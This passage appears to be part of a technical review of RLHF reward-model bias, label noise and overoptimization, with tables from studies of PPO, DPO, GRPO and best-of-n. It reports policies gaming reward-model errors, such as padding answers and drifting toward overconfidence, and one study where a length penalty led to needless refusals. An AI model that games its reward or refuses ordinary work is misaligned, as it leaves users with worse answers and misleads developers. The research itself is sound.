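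Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) reduces the errors that differ from one model to the next. With five models whose errors are independent, the variance of the average error is a fifth of a single model's. But if all five learned from the same labels and each gives lists an extra 0.20, the average does too. Taking the lowest of the five scores doesn't help, because the lowest score for a list is also about 0.20 too high. The bias is also harder to notice when the models agree, since a developer who looks for errors by checking where the models disagree will miss it.

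In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), a language-model judge rated answers selected by an ensemble of reward models above answers selected by a single reward model. But the ensemble kept the faults that all its members shared, including a preference for longer summaries of Reddit posts. Ensembles therefore help more with random label errors, which affect each model differently, than with a consistent bias in the labels.

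### Holding back the policy

Singhal and colleagues also changed PPO in four ways while leaving the labels and the reward model unchanged. They tripled the KL weight. They rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. They added σ · (1 − length/N) to the reward, where σ is the recent standard deviation of rewards and N is a maximum length, so that shorter answers receive a higher reward. They replaced outputs above a length limit with others from the same batch. The table gives the average number of tokens, with the average reward in brackets.

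| Training | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 (−0.45) | 203 (0.05) | 59 (4.4) |
| Standard PPO | 230 (0.25) | 257 (0.74) | 94 (5.5) |
| KL weight tripled | 120 (−0.06) | 250 (0.30) | 97 (5.2) |
| Rewards rescaled | 128 (−0.05) | 249 (0.40) | 82 (5.0) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 (5.2) |
| Long outputs left out | 127 (−0.13) | failed | failed |

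In every run that worked, answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than under standard PPO. The simulated annotators preferred these policies to standard PPO in 41–49% of comparisons. In the failed runs, the reward did not rise during training, as one would expect if the policy had few ways to raise it other than writing more. The balanced Stack Exchange labels made answers shorter and better liked, which also suggests that the growth in length came mainly from the reward.

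DPO can include a length penalty too. Park and colleagues subtract a fixed amount per token within the DPO objective, which in theory has the same optimum as subtracting it from the reward. Answers became shorter, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that on the Reddit summaries at β = 0.05, the win rate judged by GPT-4 fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues call the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. In 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in DPO's implicit reward on the policy's own answers, so the penalty can offset the learned preference for length without removing it.

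### From length to confidence

A length penalty can shorten answers as intended but also make them worse in a way nobody was measuring. Lamparth and colleagues show this by using GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps at β = 0.02. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward units per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

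Each trained model answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and gave the probability that each answer was right, as a measure of its confidence. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
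| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers changed after a user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes seen with it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts the policy toward another trait the reward model favours. Their explanation is that reward models already score hedged answers lower, and hedges also add tokens, so the length penalty lowers the reward for hedging further.

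The formula for the optimal policy shows how this can happen even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose length and confidence follow bell curves in the base policy's answers, with a correlation of ρ, and the reward rises by a for each standard deviation of length and by b for each standard deviation of confidence. Then

shift in confidence = (b + ρ · a) / β

in standard deviations. If longer answers tend to be more hedged, ρ is negative, and the reward for length holds confidence down. With a = b = 0.20, ρ = −0.5 and β = 0.1, confidence rises by one standard deviation. Removing the reward for length (a = 0) doubles the rise to two.

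The experiment does not confirm this explanation directly, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how much the reward model favoured confidence in the trained policies' answers. Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 points to 43, and the fall in accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 points. A shift toward confident wording does not by itself explain that fall. Another possibility is that a large penalty left the reward model's quality scores with little influence, since GRPO divides by the total spread of rewards in each group.

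The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and most changes at the middle penalty are within the margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and larger models might respond differently. They also did not check whether the penalized model refused more questions.

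A similar shift may have occurred when Miao and colleagues (2025) added a length penalty to PPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's ratings of the responses still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive caution, including needless refusals. Excessive caution is nearly the opposite of overconfidence, so a developer cannot assume that a length penalty always pushes a policy toward the same trait. They gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often the penalized and unpenalized policies refused.

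### Why tests on fixed answers miss the shift

Most tests of a corrected reward model check whether it ranks a fixed set of answers correctly and whether its scores still correlate with length. But the shift in confidence depends on ρ, which is a property of the answers the policy writes.

Suppose length and confidence are uncorrelated in the test set. Removing the reward for length then looks like a complete success, because the link between length and reward disappears and the reward for confidence stays at 0.20. With the numbers used above, the effect on a policy could be any of these:

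| Correlation of length and confidence in the base policy | Shift in confidence before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 standard deviation | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four base policies that match on every possible score on the fixed test set, even when the tester knows the true quality of every answer. After optimization, the same correction improves quality with the first policy without shifting another trait. With the second, it improves quality but shifts another trait. With the third, it lowers quality and shifts another trait, and with the fourth it only lowers quality. A larger or more varied test set does not solve the problem.

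The proof requires the test answers to come from a distribution other than the base policy's. If they come from the base policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the effect in advance by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). But a strongly optimized policy concentrates on answers the base policy rarely writes, so the estimate would then depend on very few samples.

Results from ordinary training also suggest that fixed tests predict outcomes poorly. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained policies against four reward models. The one that scored highest on RewardBench, a standard test on fixed answers, produced the policy with the lowest average performance. This is weak evidence because the policies differed by only 1.2 points in single runs.

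### What a test of a correction should measure

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without causing another problem. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the survey's own re-test. Twelve reported better answers from the trained or selected policy but did not track the other traits needed to rule out a shift. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None measured confidence in the policy's answers. Many of the corrections may still have worked.

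One recommended test is to run best-of-n or a short training run with both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the answers on quality and on at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should not use the same criteria as the reward, or it will repeat the reward's errors. Developers should try at least two base policies from different model families, because the correlations between traits may differ between families. They should also report the spread of rewards before and after the correction, since a change in scale acts like a change in β.

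Sycophancy is on the list partly because it is linked to length. In 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict and been blamed by other readers, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although the GRPO experiment found no significant change in how often the model gave in to objections. Finding no change in the listed traits does not rule out changes in traits that nobody measured.

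If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing partial corrections at several strengths. If any of them improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something that made answers better, such as the useful detail in a longer reply, and a weaker version will not fix it.

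## Whether label quality or optimization strength matters more

A developer who wants a model to write fewer lists can improve the labels or optimize less. Improving the labels can mean collecting more of them, reducing random errors, or reducing the raters' bias toward lists. Only reducing the bias weakens the reward model's learned preference for lists without also making it worse at distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

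### Two ways to cut the share of lists

In the idealized model of training, the log odds of a list rise by the reward gap divided by β. Halving the gap therefore has the same effect on lists as doubling β, which halves the optimization strength. But the two changes affect quality differently. Suppose that differences in quality make the rewards within each format normally distributed with standard deviation s. By the calculation used earlier for length, the optimal policy then raises quality by s/β standard deviations. The table uses s = 0.2 and a base policy that writes lists 20% of the time.

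| Change | Gap | β | Share of lists | Rise in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.1 | 65% | 2 |
| Gap halved | 0.10 | 0.1 | 40% | 2 |
| Strength halved | 0.20 | 0.2 | 40% | 1 |
| Strength quartered | 0.20 | 0.4 | 29% | 0.5 |
| Gap removed | 0 | 0.1 | 20% | 2 |

At a quarter of the optimization strength, the policy loses three quarters of its quality gain and still writes more lists than it did before training. Reducing the tilt in the labels would be the better choice if it were as easy as changing β.

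This argument holds only if the correction removes nothing but the tilt. Balancing the WebGPT labels by length left a reward model barely better than chance, so that correction did more harm than good. Random label errors also narrow the gap, but they shrink quality differences too, much as a larger β would.

The argument also depends on the algorithm. When answers differ only in format, halving the reward gap between formats changes nothing in best-of-n sampling or within a GRPO group. But drawing four candidates instead of eight in best-of-n sampling lowers the share of selected answers that are lists from 83% to 59%.

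Weaker optimization may not limit every trait equally. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the change in a DPO policy when the policy stayed closer to its starting point. Where that happens, halving optimization strength reduces the gain in quality more than the growth in length.

Finally, the table's figures are based on the assumption that the reward model's quality scores are accurate. Real scores contain errors, and past some point stronger optimization lowers true quality. A developer who has passed that point can optimize less and get better answers and fewer lists.

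### How true quality rises and falls

Finding that point with human raters would take very many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This reference model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the labels. The researchers then optimized against a small reward model and recorded the reference model's score as the true reward.

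They plotted the true reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: true reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b). For a reward model with a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats and is back to zero at 25 nats. For one with the same a but b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 after 25 nats.

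Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it predicted results well for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly because ln d grows more slowly than d. This second curve cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

With fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to a higher true reward and less overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training for four passes over the same comparisons did not. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how the coefficients a and b depend on the number of comparisons.

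In reinforcement learning, policies that had moved equally far from the base policy had the same true reward whatever the KL penalty, so a larger β only made training stop earlier on the same curve. The reward model therefore determined the highest true reward a policy could reach in this experiment, while β affected only how close training came to it. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their other training settings.

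They also show that simple noise cannot explain the fall in true reward. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the true reward rises by a fixed share of every gain in learned reward:

share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

Since this share is never negative, a fall requires some other kind of error, such as errors that grow as answers become less familiar.

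The same formula applies if a harmless stylistic trait replaces the noise. If quality contributes a standard deviation of 1 to the reward and style contributes 0.2, quality accounts for 96% of each gain in reward. If both contribute 0.2, quality accounts for half. Both quality and the trait increase in either case. A tilt can therefore make a trait much more common without any overoptimization, and a developer who watches only for falling quality would miss the change.

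### How much optimization the labels support

A recent result fills part of the gap that Gao and colleagues left. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true reward that depends on both the number of comparisons, M, and the KL budget, K, which is the largest divergence the developer allows:

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

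Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that could serve as replies to a given prompt.

The limit comes from picking the best of many random draws. The best of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is, on average, about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. A budget of K nats lets a policy do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers, which is about σ√(2K) above the mean. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this simplified model the labels carry no information about any others. Once the policy can pick the best of the relevant labelled answers, a larger K gives no further gain.

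A developer should therefore increase K in step with ln M. Doubling the labels supports about 0.69 more nats, about as much as doubling n adds in best-of-n sampling. Labels have steeply diminishing returns under this law. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

A reference reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt, and recorded the highest true reward each reward model reached at any n.

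For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results clearly rule out rapid growth, but ln M did almost as well as √(ln M), at 99.0%. For the two larger reward models, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M.

The same pattern appeared when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the sampled answers by exp(r/β), as the formula for the optimal policy requires. They did not train a policy, so it is not yet known whether PPO follows the same law. They increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs per prompt, so the law may not hold for a developer who collects more labels on the same prompts.

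To test noisy labels, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The peak still grew roughly as √(ln M), although the fit was slightly looser (95.1% for the smallest reward model with best-of-n). They suggest that the pattern needs more data to show clearly when labels are noisy, because the errors must first average out.

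This noise depends only on how close two answers are in true reward, so it favours no trait. If the labels did favour a trait, having more of them could do more harm. Suppose the same law applied to labels that reward quality with a standard deviation of 1 and length with a standard deviation of 0.2, with p set to 1. At the limit, a policy would lengthen its answers by about 0.7 standard deviations with 600 labels and about 1.0 with 300,000, because the larger dataset supports stronger optimization.

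### Random errors and overoptimization

Random errors make labels less informative. If raters flip a quarter of their choices at random, a 55% preference becomes 52.5%. Detecting a preference half as far from 50% takes four times as many labels, so 40,000 of these noisy labels are about as informative about small preferences as 10,000 clean ones. When there are too few labels to average the errors out, the reward model overrates some answers, and optimization pushes the policy toward them.

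In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped. Under best-of-n, overoptimization was visible with the flipped labels but hard to see with the clean ones, even with 12,500 samples per prompt.

They also tested whether a KL penalty could make up for the noise under PPO. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, only a penalty of β = 0.2 stopped the true reward from falling, and it considerably lowered the final reward. An ensemble of five reward models, using either the lowest score or a penalty for disagreement, needed only β = 0.01 and lost almost no reward. This is the most direct evidence that weakening optimization lowers quality, and that correcting errors in the reward can lower it less. However, the ensemble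 result does not carry over to a consistent bias in the labels, because all the reward models would share it.

Sample answers from Coste and colleagues show how the policies exploited the errors. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a PPO policy trained against a single reward model named the right one, then repeated in slightly different words that it is a major hub. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of content.

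*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) varied the error rate and the number of samples together. It simulates a panel of annotators, which Singhal and colleagues later used as a judge, and randomly flips a quarter of the panel's choices for training. With labels from either this noisy panel or real crowdworkers, win rates rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. Win rates did not fall with labels from GPT-4, which was given a single fixed prompt and almost always gave the same verdict on the same pair.

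In a follow-up test, the researchers trained reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels flipped and used each for best-of-n sampling. Overoptimization first appeared at 25% and generally worsened as the error rate rose. With few samples, the win rate was still rising in every case, so random error matters more under strong optimization.

It is unclear whether real raters make that many errors. Coste and colleagues chose 25% because raters disagree about that often, but two raters can disagree when only one of them is wrong. If every comparison has a right answer and each rater errs independently at a rate ε, two raters disagree on a fraction 2ε(1 − ε) of comparisons. A disagreement rate of 25% then implies an error rate of about 15%, and the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers implies about 16%. Both are below the level at which overoptimization appeared in AlpacaFarm,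 although AlpacaFarm probably added its label flips to a panel whose members already disagreed.

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge policies trained on different labels. They compared each policy with Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Policy | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44% |
| PPO, labels from the noisy simulated panel | 43% |
| PPO, labels from GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
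| PPO, labels from crowdworkers | 55% |

The two policies trained on simulated labels had similar amounts of PPO training (40 and 30 steps), yet only the one with consistent labels improved. This comparison does not isolate the effect of random error, because the panel that produced the less consistent labels also included models weaker than GPT-4. The crowdworkers' labels gave the best result although they were much less consistent than GPT-4's, so consistency is not all that matters. The policy may also have learned preferences from the crowdworkers that the human judges shared.

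Random label errors also reduced true reward in newer experiments. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), PPO with clean labels kept improving the true reward, while PPO with 30% of the labels flipped lowered it late in training. The policy trained on flipped labels also moved further from the base policy. Worse labels can therefore lead to a larger KL divergence under the same training procedure, so label quality and optimization strength are not fully independent. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that a 15% error rate lowered the true reward for every algorithm tested.

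Label noise may harm a policy more than tests of the reward model on fixed answers suggest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of its training labels were arbitrary. About half of the arbitrary labels would be right by chance, so the overall error rate would be roughly 25%, the rate at which overoptimization appeared in AlpacaFarm.

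Real label errors are also less uniform than the errors in these simulations. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. On such prompts, random errors may hide most of the difference in quality between responses, while a list or a confident tone remains easy to see. A reward model could then learn mainly a stylistic bias from hard prompts, even if the same bias is harmless on easy ones.

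### Why these experiments cannot measure a tilt

In most of these experiments, one model both supplies the labels and defines true quality. If the 70-billion-parameter reference model favours lists, its labels will too, and a policy that writes more lists will earn a higher true reward. The experiment then records the effect of this bias as an improvement.

The same problem affects AlpacaFarm. Its crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 63% for the simulated panel. Some of this preference is probably justified, but the judges share any part that isn't. Best-of-16 increased the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters, and the win rates cannot show how much of the extra text was useful.

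The lack of overoptimization with GPT-4's consistent labels therefore shows only that the policy kept improving by GPT-4's own standard. When two responses differ only in format, GPT-4 strongly prefers the one with bold text or lists, so a policy could meet that standard partly through formatting. The experiments provide good evidence about the number of labels and random error, but almost none about systematic bias.

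### A small average error can still ruin a policy

Strong optimization can fill a policy's output with overrated answers even when the reward model's average error is small. Suppose a reward model gives the correct score, 0, to 999 of every 1,000 answers from the base policy and overrates the remaining one by 2, for an average error of 0.002. At β = 1, the overrated answers make up 0.7% of the optimal policy's output. As β falls and optimization gets stronger, their share rises to 5% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

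Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), as summarized by Aouad and colleagues, proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model converges on the right rewards under certain assumptions, but that a policy trained on the fitted rewards can still fail. A more cautious method, which lowers the reward where there is little data, succeeds if the labels cover the relevant answers well enough.

Studies have reached different conclusions about how well average error on preference labels predicts the results of optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out labels are equally robust to overoptimization. Coste and colleagues found no such relation among five reward models that differed only in their random seed. Optimizing against the one with the highest error did not cause overoptimization, while optimizing against some with lower errors did. Rafailov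 and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between accuracy on preference pairs and answer quality among DPO policies of the same size.

### Blaming the labels or the optimization

Shapira and colleagues argue that the root cause of sycophancy is in the labels, which reflect raters' preferences, and not in a failure of reward modelling. They propose a penalty during training because developers often cannot remove a human bias at its source. They also see their results as support for replacing raters' judgements with explicit rules or supervision by other models. This may not help with style, because language-model judges often favour length and formatting at least as much as people do.

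They also conjecture that raters who write the prompts themselves favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. If they are right, labels from independent raters should produce less sycophantic models. A developer could test this without changing the optimization.

Some algorithms can introduce biases that are not in the reward, although the optimal policy only amplifies what is already there. PPO made answers longer on unsolvable problems even when every answer earned the same reward. Xiao and colleagues also blame the objective, because with a standard KL penalty, a model can produce the majority's preferred answer nearly all the time even when the reward accurately reflects that the majority is slim.

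Aouad and colleagues describe a consensus in favour of limiting the optimization itself by keeping the policy within a preset KL budget. Rafailov and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained policies with DPO and two similar methods at seven values of β. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With the larger budgets, the policies performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

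In the same study, adding a length penalty to DPO raised the length-corrected win rate, but the policies still overoptimized, perhaps more than before. At small KL budgets, they did worse than policies trained without the penalty. Correcting one bias therefore did not remove the need to limit optimization. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so its preferences affect the size of the differences.

The two positions are partly about different questions. The labels explain whether a model writes more or fewer lists, while the strength of optimization explains how large the change is. In the formula gap/β, a zero gap has no effect at any strength, and very weak optimization (a large β) makes almost any gap harmless. The argument for fixing the labels first is that weakening optimization also gives up real improvements. However, a developer can weaken optimization without knowing which biases the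 labels contain, which is the argument for adjusting strength first.

### An experiment that varies both

A direct comparison would vary the stylistic bias in the labels and the optimization strength together. Singhal and colleagues changed both the labels and the KL weight on the same datasets, but one at a time. The noise experiments vary optimization strength, but their label errors don't favour any particular trait.

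A reference reward model could score each answer after a program has removed its formatting. This score, q, would count as true quality, so that formatting could not affect it. A simulated rater would then prefer answer A with probability

σ(q_A − q_B + t · (list_A − list_B))

where "list" is 1 for an answer formatted as a list and 0 otherwise, and t is the planted reward gap. Values of 0, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 correspond to tilts of about 0, 2.5, 5 and 10 percentage points. The number of labels and the rate of random error would stay fixed. The researchers would train a reward model on each set of labels and a policy at each of several values of β.

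If the base policy writes lists 20% of the time and list use is unrelated to q, the idealized model predicts these shares:

| β | No gap | Gap 0.10 | Gap 0.20 | Gap 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 24% | 29% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |

The predicted share is the same whenever gap/β is the same. For example, a gap of 0.10 at β = 0.1 gives the same 40% as a gap of 0.40 at β = 0.4. If the shares in real policies differed between those two settings, the direction of the difference would show whether the tilt or the optimization strength mattered more than the formula implies. Comparing q between the two settings would show how much quality the developer gives up by tolerating a larger tilt and optimizing less.

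Adding best-of-n sampling with the same reward models would separate the effect of the reward from any effect of the training algorithm. The researchers should also measure length and confidence, since a smaller gap for lists could shift the policy toward another trait. With four random seeds for each setting, the experiment would take 48 training runs, which would be feasible with small models.
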